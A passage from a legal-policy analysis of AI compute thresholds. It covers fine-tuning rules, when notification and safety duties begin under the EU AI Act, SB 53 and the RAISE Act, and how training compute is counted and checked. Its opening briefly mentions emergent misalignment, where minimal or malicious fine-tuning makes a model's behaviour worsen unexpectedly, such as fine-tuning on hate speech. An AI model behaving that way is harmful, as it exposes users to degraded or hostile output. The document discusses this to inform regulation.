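Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that compute is a poor guide to the risk a modification creates. Even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model's behaviour worsens in unexpected ways, and a small amount of malicious data can do serious damage. They give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech.

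A lower compute threshold wouldn't solve this. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model, originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, on another 10 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, which would cost around four dollars at the price used above. The one-third threshold is 500,000 times that compute, and even a 1% threshold would be 15,000 times as much. Any threshold low enough to cover this modification would also cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model.

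Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. A company below the threshold would become a provider if the review found major risks. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass the review, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. They decide against requiring every fine-tuner to show by testing that it hasn't materially changed the model's risks, because they conclude that this would overburden companies without the necessary staff.

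Having a company review its data and plans would be cheaper than full testing and would catch obvious dangers. It would be less likely to catch emergent misalignment, because an unexpected effect is hard to predict from data and plans. It would also give companies a reason not to look closely for major risks, since finding one would bring new duties.

For systemic-risk models, it makes more sense to require the original provider to test what fine-tuning with little compute can do. Otherwise, thousands of modifiers would each have to run the same tests. This requirement also fits the Commission's reasoning, which treats only the effects of large modifications as unforeseeable. It would do little for models below 10^25 FLOP, whose providers have no duty to assess systemic risk, or for open-weight models once people have downloaded them.

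Hacker and Holweg argue that modifiers below the one-third threshold may still be liable for harm under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive or national tort law. The AI Act also has separate rules for AI systems, the products built on models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that repurposing a system for a high-risk area can bring new requirements. Whether they apply doesn't depend on how much compute the company has used.

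## Do duties begin with planned compute or with compute already used?

A developer usually knows in advance that a model will pass a compute threshold. Suppose a company decides in March to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, starts on 1 April and trains at a steady rate for 100 days. The model passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after five days and the American threshold of 10^26 after fifty.

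Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the Commission if it plans to train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, but most of its other duties begin when the model's training compute passes that total. In California, and in New York from 1 January 2027, the law covers a company as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the state's compute threshold. The revoked US federal order even covered companies that had only shown an intention to develop such a model.

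### Notifying the Commission

Article 52(1) of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The Act can rely on forecasts because, according to Recital 112, providers allocate computing resources in advance.

The European Commission concludes in its non-binding guidelines that providers should estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period begins. If it is below, the provider should keep comparing the model's actual and expected compute with the threshold during training and for the rest of the model's life.

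The guidelines also lower the standard of certainty. The Act requires notice when it "becomes known" that the model will pass the threshold, whereas the Commission would require it once the provider can reasonably foresee that passing is "reasonably likely". Under the Commission's wording, a company that sees a 60% chance of approving a longer run that would pass the threshold might already have to give notice. It could reasonably object that the Act doesn't require notice until it knows the model will pass.

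A model can also reach the threshold in less than two weeks. Nvidia's H100 chip has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 20,000 of them perform 10^25 operations in under twelve days. A provider that finished its estimate the day training began could therefore notify on the fourteenth day, after the model had passed the threshold. The Act also requires notice "without delay", which should rule out deliberate waiting, but it doesn't require notice before training starts. Article 52 also doesn't require a provider to wait for a reply.

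### When the EU's main duties begin

The other systemic-risk duties, such as evaluating the model, begin later than the duty to notify. According to the European Commission, they apply once the model meets the condition for classification. The Act's presumption depends on the computation "used" for training, so planned operations don't trigger it. In the example, the company would have to notify in March, and the other duties would begin five days into training.

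A provider can't delay these duties by failing to notify the Commission, which can designate the model without a notification and fine the provider. The duties still apply from when the model met the condition.

Another passage in the guidelines suggests an earlier date, because the Commission says that risk assessment must continue throughout a model's "entire lifecycle", which begins with the large pre-training run. A model that reaches 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP over 100 days would cross the 10^25 threshold about 91 days after that run begins. The later date is the better reading, because the compute presumption doesn't put the model in the systemic-risk class until then. In practice, though, a provider that expects to cross the threshold would have to start testing and keeping records early, since it couldn't reconstruct three months of risk assessment afterwards.

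The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, so some providers might argue that no duties apply until release. Read broadly, the exclusion would cover every unreleased model and make early notification pointless. That reading would also be hard to reconcile with Article 55, which covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.

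The exclusion may still protect a company that never plans to release its model. When the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected notice within two weeks from providers that had trained, were training or were planning to train a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market". On that wording, early notice depends on a plan to market the model as well as on planned compute. A company that keeps its model in-house can still fall within the rules, because the Commission treats some internal uses, such as in processes essential to a service for customers, as placing the model on the market.

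For companies that follow the EU's voluntary code, one substantial task starts with planned compute. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted under Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and other working-group chairs, requires a safety framework within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release. If the provider of the 1.1 × 10^25 model notified on the first day of training, its framework would be due nine weeks before the model passed the threshold. The code also requires lighter tests throughout development, at points that a company may define by training compute. The full risk assessment is not due until shortly before release.

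### What developers know, and when

The earlier a developer can be said to know its total training compute, the more warning the Commission gets. In a study for the Commission's research service, Erben and colleagues describe six points at which a developer's knowledge of that total improves.

| Point in development | Timing | What the developer knows | Drawback for notification |
|---|---|---|---|
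| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, rough model size, maximum available compute | Very high uncertainty |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Model structure, amount of data, preliminary training plan | Compute estimate still quite uncertain |
| Scaling experiments (small trial runs) | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and training settings | Method may still change |
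| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | First day | Actual use of the chips | Developer has already committed large sums |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Final total | Too late for prevention |

Erben and colleagues recommend notification when the developer commits its resources, because the estimate is then reliable and most of the compute is still unused. Their timings are approximate because they had little public information on how companies plan their training and drew partly on informal conversations with employees.

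The study also gives inconsistent lead times for what seems to be the same event. The table puts the commitment of resources between a few days and two weeks before training. The executive summary says developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training that they will pass the threshold. It then recommends notice when they finalise their compute allocation, "typically 3-4 weeks before training begins".

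How early a provider knows it will reach the compute threshold determines whether the Commission receives notice before training starts. If the provider knows three to four weeks before the start and takes the full two weeks allowed to notify, notice arrives one to two weeks before training starts. If it knows one to three weeks ahead, notice could arrive between a week before the start and a week after it. If it knows only three days ahead, notice could arrive on the eleventh day of training.

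Erben and colleagues propose notification in stages: a first notice when the provider finalises its compute allocation, a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final. This would suit the information available at each stage better than a single notice, because before training a provider can describe its chips and its plan but can't yet test the model. Early notification is awkward for a provider that wants to contest the classification, because the Act requires it to submit its arguments with the notification. Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider could compare the planned model with existing ones.

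### Intent in the American texts

The revoked Executive Order 14110 also covered companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" powerful models, according to the preamble of Commerce's 2024 proposal in the Federal Register. The word "demonstrating" suggests outward evidence of intent, such as an order for chips, but doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

Commerce's proposal, which never took effect, would have replaced this vague phrase with a fixed period. Each quarterly report would have covered that quarter's activities and those planned for the next six months. A run planned well ahead would first have appeared in the report for a quarter ending three to six months before the run began. For example, a run due to start on 1 November would first have appeared in the report for the quarter ending 30 June, since it was more than six months away on 31 March. If a company planned and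 started a run in the same quarter, Commerce would have learned of it only after the run had begun.

Erben and colleagues' timetable implies that many of these early reports would have rested on very uncertain plans. Rough forecasts were still useful to Commerce, even if some planned runs never happened, because the department wanted to know how many companies were developing such models or planned to, partly to decide whether the government should stimulate their development for national defence.

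California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has at least "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act uses the same definition. Once training has started, the compute the company "intends to use" is enough to meet the test. A company that has reserved chips for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, but has never trained such a model, therefore becomes a frontier developer only when training starts.

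The words "intends to use" fit awkwardly with the definition of a frontier model, which is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, that definition excludes an unfinished model that has used 6 × 10^25 operations, even if its developer plans to use 2 × 10^26. But that reading would leave "intends to use" with almost no effect, so a court would probably judge an unfinished model by its intended total. The question matters for safety incidents during training, because the duty to report them applies to incidents involving a developer's "frontier models".

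Only some of the duties begin at deployment, which means making the model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. Sending an unfinished model to an outside tester therefore isn't deployment. The table follows New York's text and assumes that a model in training is judged by its intended total compute.

| Duty under the amended RAISE Act | Who has it | When it applies |
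|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Summaries of risk assessments in that report | Large frontier developers | Before or at deployment |
| Published safety framework | Large frontier developers | Once training has started |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
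| Critical safety incident reports | Every frontier developer | Within 72 hours of having enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | Large frontier developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York |

California divides its duties in much the same way but does not require a disclosure statement. In New York, a company becomes a frontier developer only when it starts training its first frontier model, but a large frontier developer may not develop such a model without a current statement. The company would have to file before the law formally covers it to avoid breaking the law on its first day of training.

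A developer's status can also change partway through a training run, because whether it counts as "large" depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year. If a company first earned more than $500 million in 2027 and had a run in progress at the end of that year, it would take on the additional duties on 1 January 2028, whatever its compute total that day.

### Four difficult cases

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold, but abandons the run at 40% of that, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The company had to notify the Commission because of its plan, but the main duties never begin because the total never passes 10^25. Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing the notice. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* partly deals with this by treating companies' statements to the regulator about future developments as subject to change. A company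 that follows the code might still have had to finish its safety framework if it abandoned the run more than four weeks after notifying.

In California and New York, the equivalent run stops at 8 × 10^25 of a planned 2 × 10^26 operations. The company was a frontier developer during the run because it intended to pass the threshold. After cancelling, it has not used enough compute and no longer "intends" to, so it probably stops being a frontier developer unless it has another frontier model. It could also release the unfinished model without a transparency report, since the model is below the threshold.

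Commerce's proposal would have kept a company reporting the longest after it abandoned a training run. Under the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register, a company that had filed once and no longer met the requirements would have had to keep filing until it had submitted seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed, which could mean nearly two more years of reporting.

Suppose a provider estimates that a training run will use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, finds that the model is still improving, and extends the run to 1.1 × 10^25. It did not have to notify at the start. The two-week notification period begins when it decides on the extension, or earlier if its monitoring already shows that the model will pass the threshold. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in a provider's estimate, so the final total, 22% higher, doesn't by itself show that the first estimate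 was careless. But the provider must still notify once it learns that the model will pass the threshold. If a provider's estimate is above about 7.7 × 10^24, the actual total could exceed the threshold while staying within the 30% margin, so the provider should watch that total closely.

In the equivalent American case, a company plans to use 9 × 10^25 operations and later raises the plan to 1.1 × 10^26. It becomes a frontier developer when it decides to extend training, even if it has used only 8 × 10^25 by then. If it makes no such decision but miscounts, it becomes one when the total passes 10^26. New York's text gives large companies no grace period for publishing their first framework, so one that plans to stop just below the threshold would be wise to prepare a framework anyway.

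If a provider releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later commits to another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, it must notify the Commission when it commits to the extra training, because the Commission counts both stages towards the same model. The main duties begin when the total passes 10^25 FLOP, by which time an earlier version is already in public use. *Recital 112* says early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, since safeguards may be harder to apply afterwards. In this example, the provider didn't have to give notice before the first release because it hadn't yet planned to pass the threshold.

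When duties begin could also depend on when a model was first released. Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies this extra time to a model's entire lifecycle. A model released in June 2025 and trained past the threshold in late 2026 therefore appears to get the extra time. A similar model first released in September 2025 would not, which gives companies some reason to keep updating an old model until August 2027.

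Suppose the first release used 9 × 10^25 operations and the reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10^25. Under the American laws, the company becomes a frontier developer when it begins the reinforcement learning, provided it already intends to pass 10^26. It must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the updated version, but not for the first release. The report is required even if the update is too small to be a substantial modification, because the updated version is the company's first frontier model and so counts as a new one.

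Suppose a provider trains one model continuously without a fixed compute budget, using 10^24 FLOP a month, and plans to stop when progress slows. If it continues, the total will pass the EU's threshold after ten months. It is hard to say when the provider "knows" this. It might know when it rents chips for a year, or only in the ninth month. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notice when a provider commits to training that will pass the threshold within a defined period. With a six-month period, this provider would notify after four months. The Act doesn't set such a period.

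Under the Californian and New York definition, a developer that has not set a compute budget can say it does not intend to pass 10^26 operations. An intention to continue for as long as training is worthwhile might qualify, but that would be difficult to prove while the outcome is uncertain. The definition clearly covers the developer once it has passed 10^26. Commerce's six-month period would probably have worked better, since a company could project its use over six months without deciding on a final total.

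### Early warning against proof of intent

Large training runs leave more evidence of intent than most business plans do. A company has to reserve chips, prepare data and approve spending, and it usually runs smaller experiments first. A regulator with access to records of these steps could often show what the company planned. This would be harder if managers approved training in stages, each ending just below the threshold, and decided later whether to continue. Managers may do this honestly to control costs, but the records might look the same if they were trying to delay regulation.

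The EU's approach limits what a provider can gain from this ambiguity. The provider's plan affects when notice is due, but the main duties depend on actual compute, so a dispute about intent concerns only how late the notice was. In California and New York, intent decides whether a first-time developer has any duties from the start of training until its total passes 10^26, which is the first fifty days in the 100-day example. A developer that successfully denied its intent could avoid reporting incidents during that time, and a large company could also avoid publishing a framework.

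Early notice is most useful for preparing tests. Erben and colleagues give the example of a regulator that needs four weeks to set up evaluations and assign experts. Training typically takes two to six months, so notice on the first day would usually leave enough time. An extra week or two of notice before training would matter more if the regulator could stop the run, but Article 52 gives it no such power at that stage. This weakens the study's objection that notice at the start of training comes too late for prevention, at least under the present Act.

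A fixed forecasting period, like the one in Commerce's proposal, would reduce the need to prove intent. A regulator could require notice when a company's reserved chips and current rate of training put a model on course to pass the threshold within, say, three months. This would cover continuous training and make staged approvals less useful. It would also produce some false alarms, because companies use the same chips to serve customers and may cancel runs. Those false alarms would do little harm if the forecast triggered only a short notice and the heavier duties began only when the compute already used passed the threshold.

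## What total does the same model reach under each law?

The laws' definitions can give different totals for the same training history, but the difference changes a company's duties only when the model is close to a threshold. An invented model shows where this happens. It has 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11), and its developer uses compute for seven things:

- Pre-training on 35 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^25 operations.
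- Reinforcement-learning updates on 5 trillion tokens take 1.2 × 10^25.
- Rollouts for those updates come to 10 trillion tokens, half of which the developer discards. Generating them takes 8 × 10^24.
- A separate, older model of the same size generates 10 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, which also takes 8 × 10^24. The developer keeps the best 2 trillion tokens for training.
- Training a reward model takes 5 × 10^24.
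- Evaluations take 2 × 10^24.
- Failed experiments take 3 × 10^25.

Pre-training alone takes 8.4 × 10^25 operations, and all the parameter updates together take 9.6 × 10^25. Adding rollouts raises the total to 1.04 × 10^26, and adding private synthetic data raises it to 1.12 × 10^26. The last three items bring it to 1.49 × 10^26. Whether the model exceeds the American threshold of 10^26 can therefore depend on whether rollouts are counted.

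### The American laws

The model most likely reaches a total of 1.04 × 10^26 under both California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws clearly include reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 9.6 × 10^25. The higher figure depends on also counting rollouts, which neither law mentions, but the phrase "computing for" in both laws probably covers them.

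Counting the discarded rollouts requires a second step of interpretation. If only the rollouts used in training count, they add 4 × 10^24 and the total is exactly 10^26. The model would then fall outside both laws, which require a total above 10^26.

Leaving out the other four items is also an interpretation, since neither law lists any exclusions. Of the four, synthetic data is the hardest to decide. A court that counted synthetic data but not rollouts would also reach 1.04 × 10^26, because the two use the same amount of compute in this example.

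The older federal texts are harder to apply. The revoked Executive Order 14110 had no rule for adding stages together, so the total under it could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, which never took effect, probably compared each run with the threshold separately, so the largest figure to compare would have been 8.4 × 10^25, from pre-training.

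Commerce's rescinded export rule would probably have covered the model. Updates on rollouts make up 12.5% of its training operations, above the 10% at which the rule began to count the generation of unpublished data. Even without the discarded rollouts, the total would have been exactly 10^26, which met the rule's threshold of "10^26 or more". Generating the synthetic data would not have counted, because only 5% of the training tokens came from the older model.

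Under SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, the total is most likely 8.4 × 10^25 operations, because the bill probably didn't count later reinforcement learning. If it did, the total would be 1.04 × 10^26, and the model would also have to meet the bill's cost test to be covered. Training would cost $104 million at a dollar per 10^18 operations, just above the $100 million minimum, but at 95 cents it would cost $99 million and the bill wouldn't cover the model.

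### A tenth of the tokens

The full-size model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 on every count, but a smaller training run might not. Suppose the developer keeps the same 400 billion parameters but uses a tenth of the tokens at every stage and a tenth of the compute on the last three items. The five totals become 8.4 × 10^24, 9.6 × 10^24, 1.04 × 10^25, 1.12 × 10^25 and 1.49 × 10^25. Only the first two are below the EU's threshold, while all five are far below the American one.

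The model reaches 1.12 × 10^25 floating-point operations under the AI Act, as the European Commission interprets it in its non-binding guidelines. The guidelines expressly include everything in that total except rollouts, which fall under their general rule. Counting rollouts is therefore an interpretation, though a safer one than under the American laws.

The result also depends less on that interpretation. Without rollouts, the synthetic data still brings the total to 1.04 × 10^25. The provider would have to exclude both the rollouts and the synthetic data to stay below the threshold, but the Act's recital lists synthetic data generation as an example of compute that counts.

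The last three items don't count toward the EU total, assuming that only people learn from the failed experiments. Running the reward model probably does count. If it had 400 billion parameters and read every rollout once, it would add 8 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as generating the rollouts did. The example leaves this out because it assumes a reward model that takes little compute to run.

Erben and colleagues would count 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, including the rollouts but not the reusable synthetic data. Under their proposed 20% rule, a developer could have argued that it didn't need to track the reinforcement-learning stage in detail, because the updates and rollouts together make up 19% of that total. This would have hidden the operations that take the model over the threshold.

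Measurement error can matter as much as the definition here. The European Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a provider whose true total was 1.12 × 10^25 could report as little as about 8.6 × 10^24.

### Changing one thing at a time

If the developer publishes all its synthetic data, the smaller model's EU total falls to 1.04 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold because of the rollouts. Publishing the rollouts too might reduce it to 9.6 × 10^24, since they are also data generated by a model, but it is unclear whether the exemption for public synthetic data covers them. The American totals don't change, because they probably didn't include the synthetic data.

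Suppose the synthetic data instead comes from a teacher model with 2 trillion parameters, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Generating a trillion tokens then takes 4 × 10^24 operations instead of 8 × 10^23, so the smaller model's EU total rises to 1.44 × 10^25. This total excludes the teacher's own training, which the guidelines exempt. Including it would raise the total to about 2.1 × 10^26, which exceeds even the American threshold.

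Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary, instead concludes that under the guidelines a distilled model's compute includes the original model's. This is hard to reconcile with the exemption for parent models, except perhaps when a company distils its own model. In California and New York, the student's total stays at 1.04 × 10^26 for the full-size model, however much compute the teacher used.

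In the last variation, another firm pre-trains the full-size model and the developer adds only the reinforcement learning. The finished model still took 1.04 × 10^26 operations to train and is probably a frontier model in California and New York. But the other firm used 8.4 × 10^25 operations and the developer used 2 × 10^25, so if each firm counts only its own compute, neither is a frontier developer.

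In the EU, the first firm's model already has systemic risk, and the second firm becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original compute. If the first firm also generated the synthetic data, the second firm uses 22% of the original compute. If the second firm generated the data, as practice problems for reinforcement learning, its modification takes 2.8 × 10^25 operations, which is exactly a third of 8.4 × 10^25. The second firm is therefore not a provider, but one more operation would make it one.

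In the smaller version, neither firm clearly has to notify the Commission. The modified model reaches 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, but the first firm's own total is below the threshold. Because the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, only the second firm's parameter updates count towards the one-third test, and they come to 14% of the original's training compute.

The table compares the full-size model with the American threshold of 10^26 and the smaller model with the EU's 10^25. Brackets show the total under the main alternative reading.

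| Law and status | Unchanged model | Synthetic data made public | Larger teacher | Base model from another firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Unclear: 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26 | No change | No change | Same range; unclear which firm reports |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 8.4 × 10^25, below (1.04 × 10^26 if reinforcement learning counts) | No change | No change | Below; the base is too small for the fine-tuning route |
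| SB 53 (in force) and RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 1.04 × 10^26, above (9.6 × 10^25 without rollouts) | No change | No change | 1.04 × 10^26, above, but probably no frontier developer |
| EU AI Act (in force), with the non-binding guidelines | 1.12 × 10^25, above (1.04 × 10^25 without rollouts) | 1.04 × 10^25, above (9.6 × 10^24 without rollouts) | 1.44 × 10^25, above (1.36 × 10^25 without rollouts) | 1.12 × 10^25, above, but no firm clearly has to notify |

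Including or excluding training done for another model, such as a teacher, can change the total most. Whether the work is assigned to one firm or two matters just as much in practice, because splitting it can leave a model above the threshold with nobody responsible for it. Failed experiments have the next largest effect, at a fifth of all the compute the developer used. Adding reinforcement-learning updates to pre-training raises the total by 14%, while rollouts and synthetic data each add only about 8% to the compute used for parameter updates.

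Those last two items decide the outcome here because the example model is close to the threshold. With these proportions, the rollout question affects only models whose parameter updates take between about 9.2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. For most other models, the tenfold difference between the EU and American thresholds matters much more than how each law counts compute.

### How real training budgets divide

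The invented developer spends 19% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, including rollouts, which is close to the roughly 20% that DeepSeek-R1 used after pre-training. A 19% share would have been high for a 2024 model. Meta's Llama 3 405B has almost the same number of parameters as the invented model, and Erben and colleagues estimate that its supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) took 3.5 × 10^23 operations, about 1% of its pre-training compute.

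Some developers now probably spend a larger share of their training compute on reinforcement learning. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a "massive shift" at leading developers from larger pre-training runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, the coding company Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pre-training the base model. One product is weak evidence about the industry. But if reinforcement learning took as much compute as pre-training, with the same proportion of rollouts, whether rollouts count would matter for models whose updates took between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

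Most published breakdowns cover much smaller models and give chip-hours, which can be a poor guide to operations. In *EngGPT2*, however, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) calculated the operations used to train the Italian model of that name by multiplying the hours for each training phase by the speed their chips actually reached. Pre-training took 5.5 × 10^22 of the 5.7 × 10^22 operations, and they compared the total with the EU's threshold of 10^25. Post-training used 1.6% of the chip-hours but only 0.6% of the operations, because the chips spent much of that time waiting or generating text one token at a time.

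The gap is wider for Olmo 3, a family of open models from AllenAI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports 1.12 million chip-hours for the 32-billion-parameter base model, which the reasoning and non-reasoning versions share. Post-training the reasoning version took another 96,561 chip-hours, or 8% of the combined total.

The share of operations was much smaller, with the reinforcement-learning updates adding about 0.2% to pre-training. The updates covered 18.7 billion tokens, or about 3.6 × 10^21 operations at six per parameter for each token. Pre-training took about 1.05 million hours on H100 chips, or roughly 1.9 × 10^24 operations at half their rated speed. Morrison and colleagues found that generating rollouts accounted for 87% of the energy used in the reasoning model's post-training, while the chips doing the updates sat idle about three-quarters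 of the time. The invented model's 40:60 split between rollouts and updates is compatible with this because it counts operations, regardless of how long they take.

When a company starts from an existing model, though, reinforcement learning can be most of the compute it uses. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the main reinforcement-learning stage took 1,697 chip-hours, while continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation took 327 in total. Including failed attempts, reinforcement learning took 2,472. That may still be small next to the original pre-training, which is the amount that matters for the EU's one-third test.

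Developers don't always report the compute that the laws treat differently. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 53,000 chip-hours, of which supervised fine-tuning took 32% and the final reinforcement-learning run just over 1%. The figure leaves out discarded runs, experiments and the use of models to translate text. If the developer trained on those translations and kept them private, the EU's count would include the compute that produced them.

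Generating synthetic data can take far more than the 7% of the EU total it accounts for in the example. AllenAI used about 4.9 million chip-hours to generate data for Olmo 3, but on a different and less powerful chip, so the most useful comparison is emissions. Morrison and colleagues estimate 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for data generation and 647 tonnes for all the final training runs. Much of this compute would probably be exempt in the EU because AllenAI publishes its training data. A company that did the same work without publishing its data would have to count it.

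The 3 × 10^25 for failed experiments is probably the example's least realistic figure. For Olmo 3, development work such as trial and failed runs took 82% of the chip-hours, not counting data generation. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), explains part of this. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates (which set how strongly each update changes the model) in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours.

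Final training runs also seem to account for a minority of compute at commercial developers. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. These estimates have wide margins of error and measure dollars rather than computation. The rest of the spending also includes generating synthetic data, some of which the EU would count.

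At Olmo 3's ratio of development to final training, a model with a final total of 1.04 × 10^26 operations would use about 4.8 × 10^26 in development, sixteen times the example's figure for failed experiments. The actual number would be lower, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs. Even so, a law that counted development could cover a model whose final training used only a fifth of the threshold. In the EU, a strict reading of the exemption for lessons learnt by humans could add more operations than rollouts and synthetic data combined.

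## Who must report the compute figure, and can anyone check it?

In the EU, a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must send its compute figure to the European Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand the records behind that figure. California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's amended RAISE Act (effective 1 January 2027) leave the calculation to the developer and don't require it to show anyone the result. If the developer in the last example left out its rollouts and calculated 9.6 × 10^25 operations, neither state would have a filing to check.

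### What developers must disclose

Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, a notification should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider made it, including any approximations. Erben and colleagues recommended also asking for details such as the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the size of the dataset and the planned training time. An official could then redo the calculation without having to request those inputs separately.

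A provider that puts its total at 9.9 × 10^24 sends no notification, but it should still have a figure on file. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can ask to see. The part that Erben and colleagues quote includes "the computational resources used to train the model", training time and energy use. The EU's voluntary code of practice has a standard form for it, with entries for training time and computation.

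This file is a limited check on providers just below the threshold. Open-source providers can be exempt from keeping it if their models don't have systemic risk. The figure may also include only the compute used for parameter updates, which is how the guidelines count it for ordinary models. The file for the smaller model in the last section would then list 9.6 × 10^24, although the model's cumulative total was 1.12 × 10^25.

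The American transparency reports do not have to include the compute total that made a model a frontier model. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act lists seven required items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. SB 53 has the same list. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments.

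New York's separate disclosure statement covers a large developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The new state office can require more information in the statement and adopt additional reporting rules, so it could ask for compute figures without a new law. If it required developers to publish them, some would probably redact them as trade secrets. The act allows this in published documents as long as the developer keeps the full version for five years.

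| Document | Who must produce it | Compute figure | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Providers of models that pass, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP | Yes, with the estimation method | The Commission |
| EU technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for some open-source ones | Yes | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Transparency report, SB 53 and RAISE Act | Every frontier developer | No | The public |
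| Disclosure statement, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Not listed, but the office could require it | The state office, which publishes a list of filers |

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to publish a required report, and up to $3 million for each later violation. To show that a missing report was due, the attorney general would have to prove that the model's training compute had passed 10^26 operations. The act gives the attorney general no special right to inspect training records, so they would have to get the evidence through general investigative powers or the lawsuit.

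### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission lets providers choose their own estimation method and describes two. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U the average share of that speed they reached. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

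The Commission uses this method for its Model H, a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Chip-hours already combine N and L. With a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is

370,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

(The guidelines give 6.5 × 10^23.)

The architecture-based method counts the operations in all the forward and backward passes. For large dense language models, this gives the usual 6PD. For the Commission's Model A, the 3.8-billion-parameter example worked out earlier, the total came to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

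Applying both methods to the same model, which the Commission doesn't do, shows how far their results can differ. An H100 at half speed performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so Model A's total would take about 42,000 chip-hours. Model H is harder to reconcile because, by the 6PD formula, a model with 1 billion parameters would need about 110 trillion tokens to use 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is three times as many tokens as any other model in the Commission's list.

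Low utilisation could explain part of this gap. Erben and colleagues put the normal range at 20% to 60%, but even at 20% Model H would have needed 44 trillion tokens. The chip-hours probably included other work, such as running a teacher model. A regulator who saw only the hardware estimate could not detect this.

Utilisation is also the input that outsiders find hardest to check. Developers commonly work it out from the number of tokens they process per second:

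U = 6P × (tokens per second) / (N × H)

If a provider puts this value into the hardware formula, N and H cancel out, leaving 6P × (tokens per second) × L, which is 6PD again. The two estimates then agree because they are the same calculation. Comparing them is a real check only if the provider measures utilisation independently, for example with counters on the chips.

The architecture-based method also has problems. Its result for a "mixture of experts" model depends on which parameters are counted, and Erben and colleagues recommend counting only those active for each token. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, with 40 billion of its 600 billion parameters active for each token, this gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and only this higher figure exceeds the EU's threshold. The Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters, but the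 Commission offers it only for dense models.

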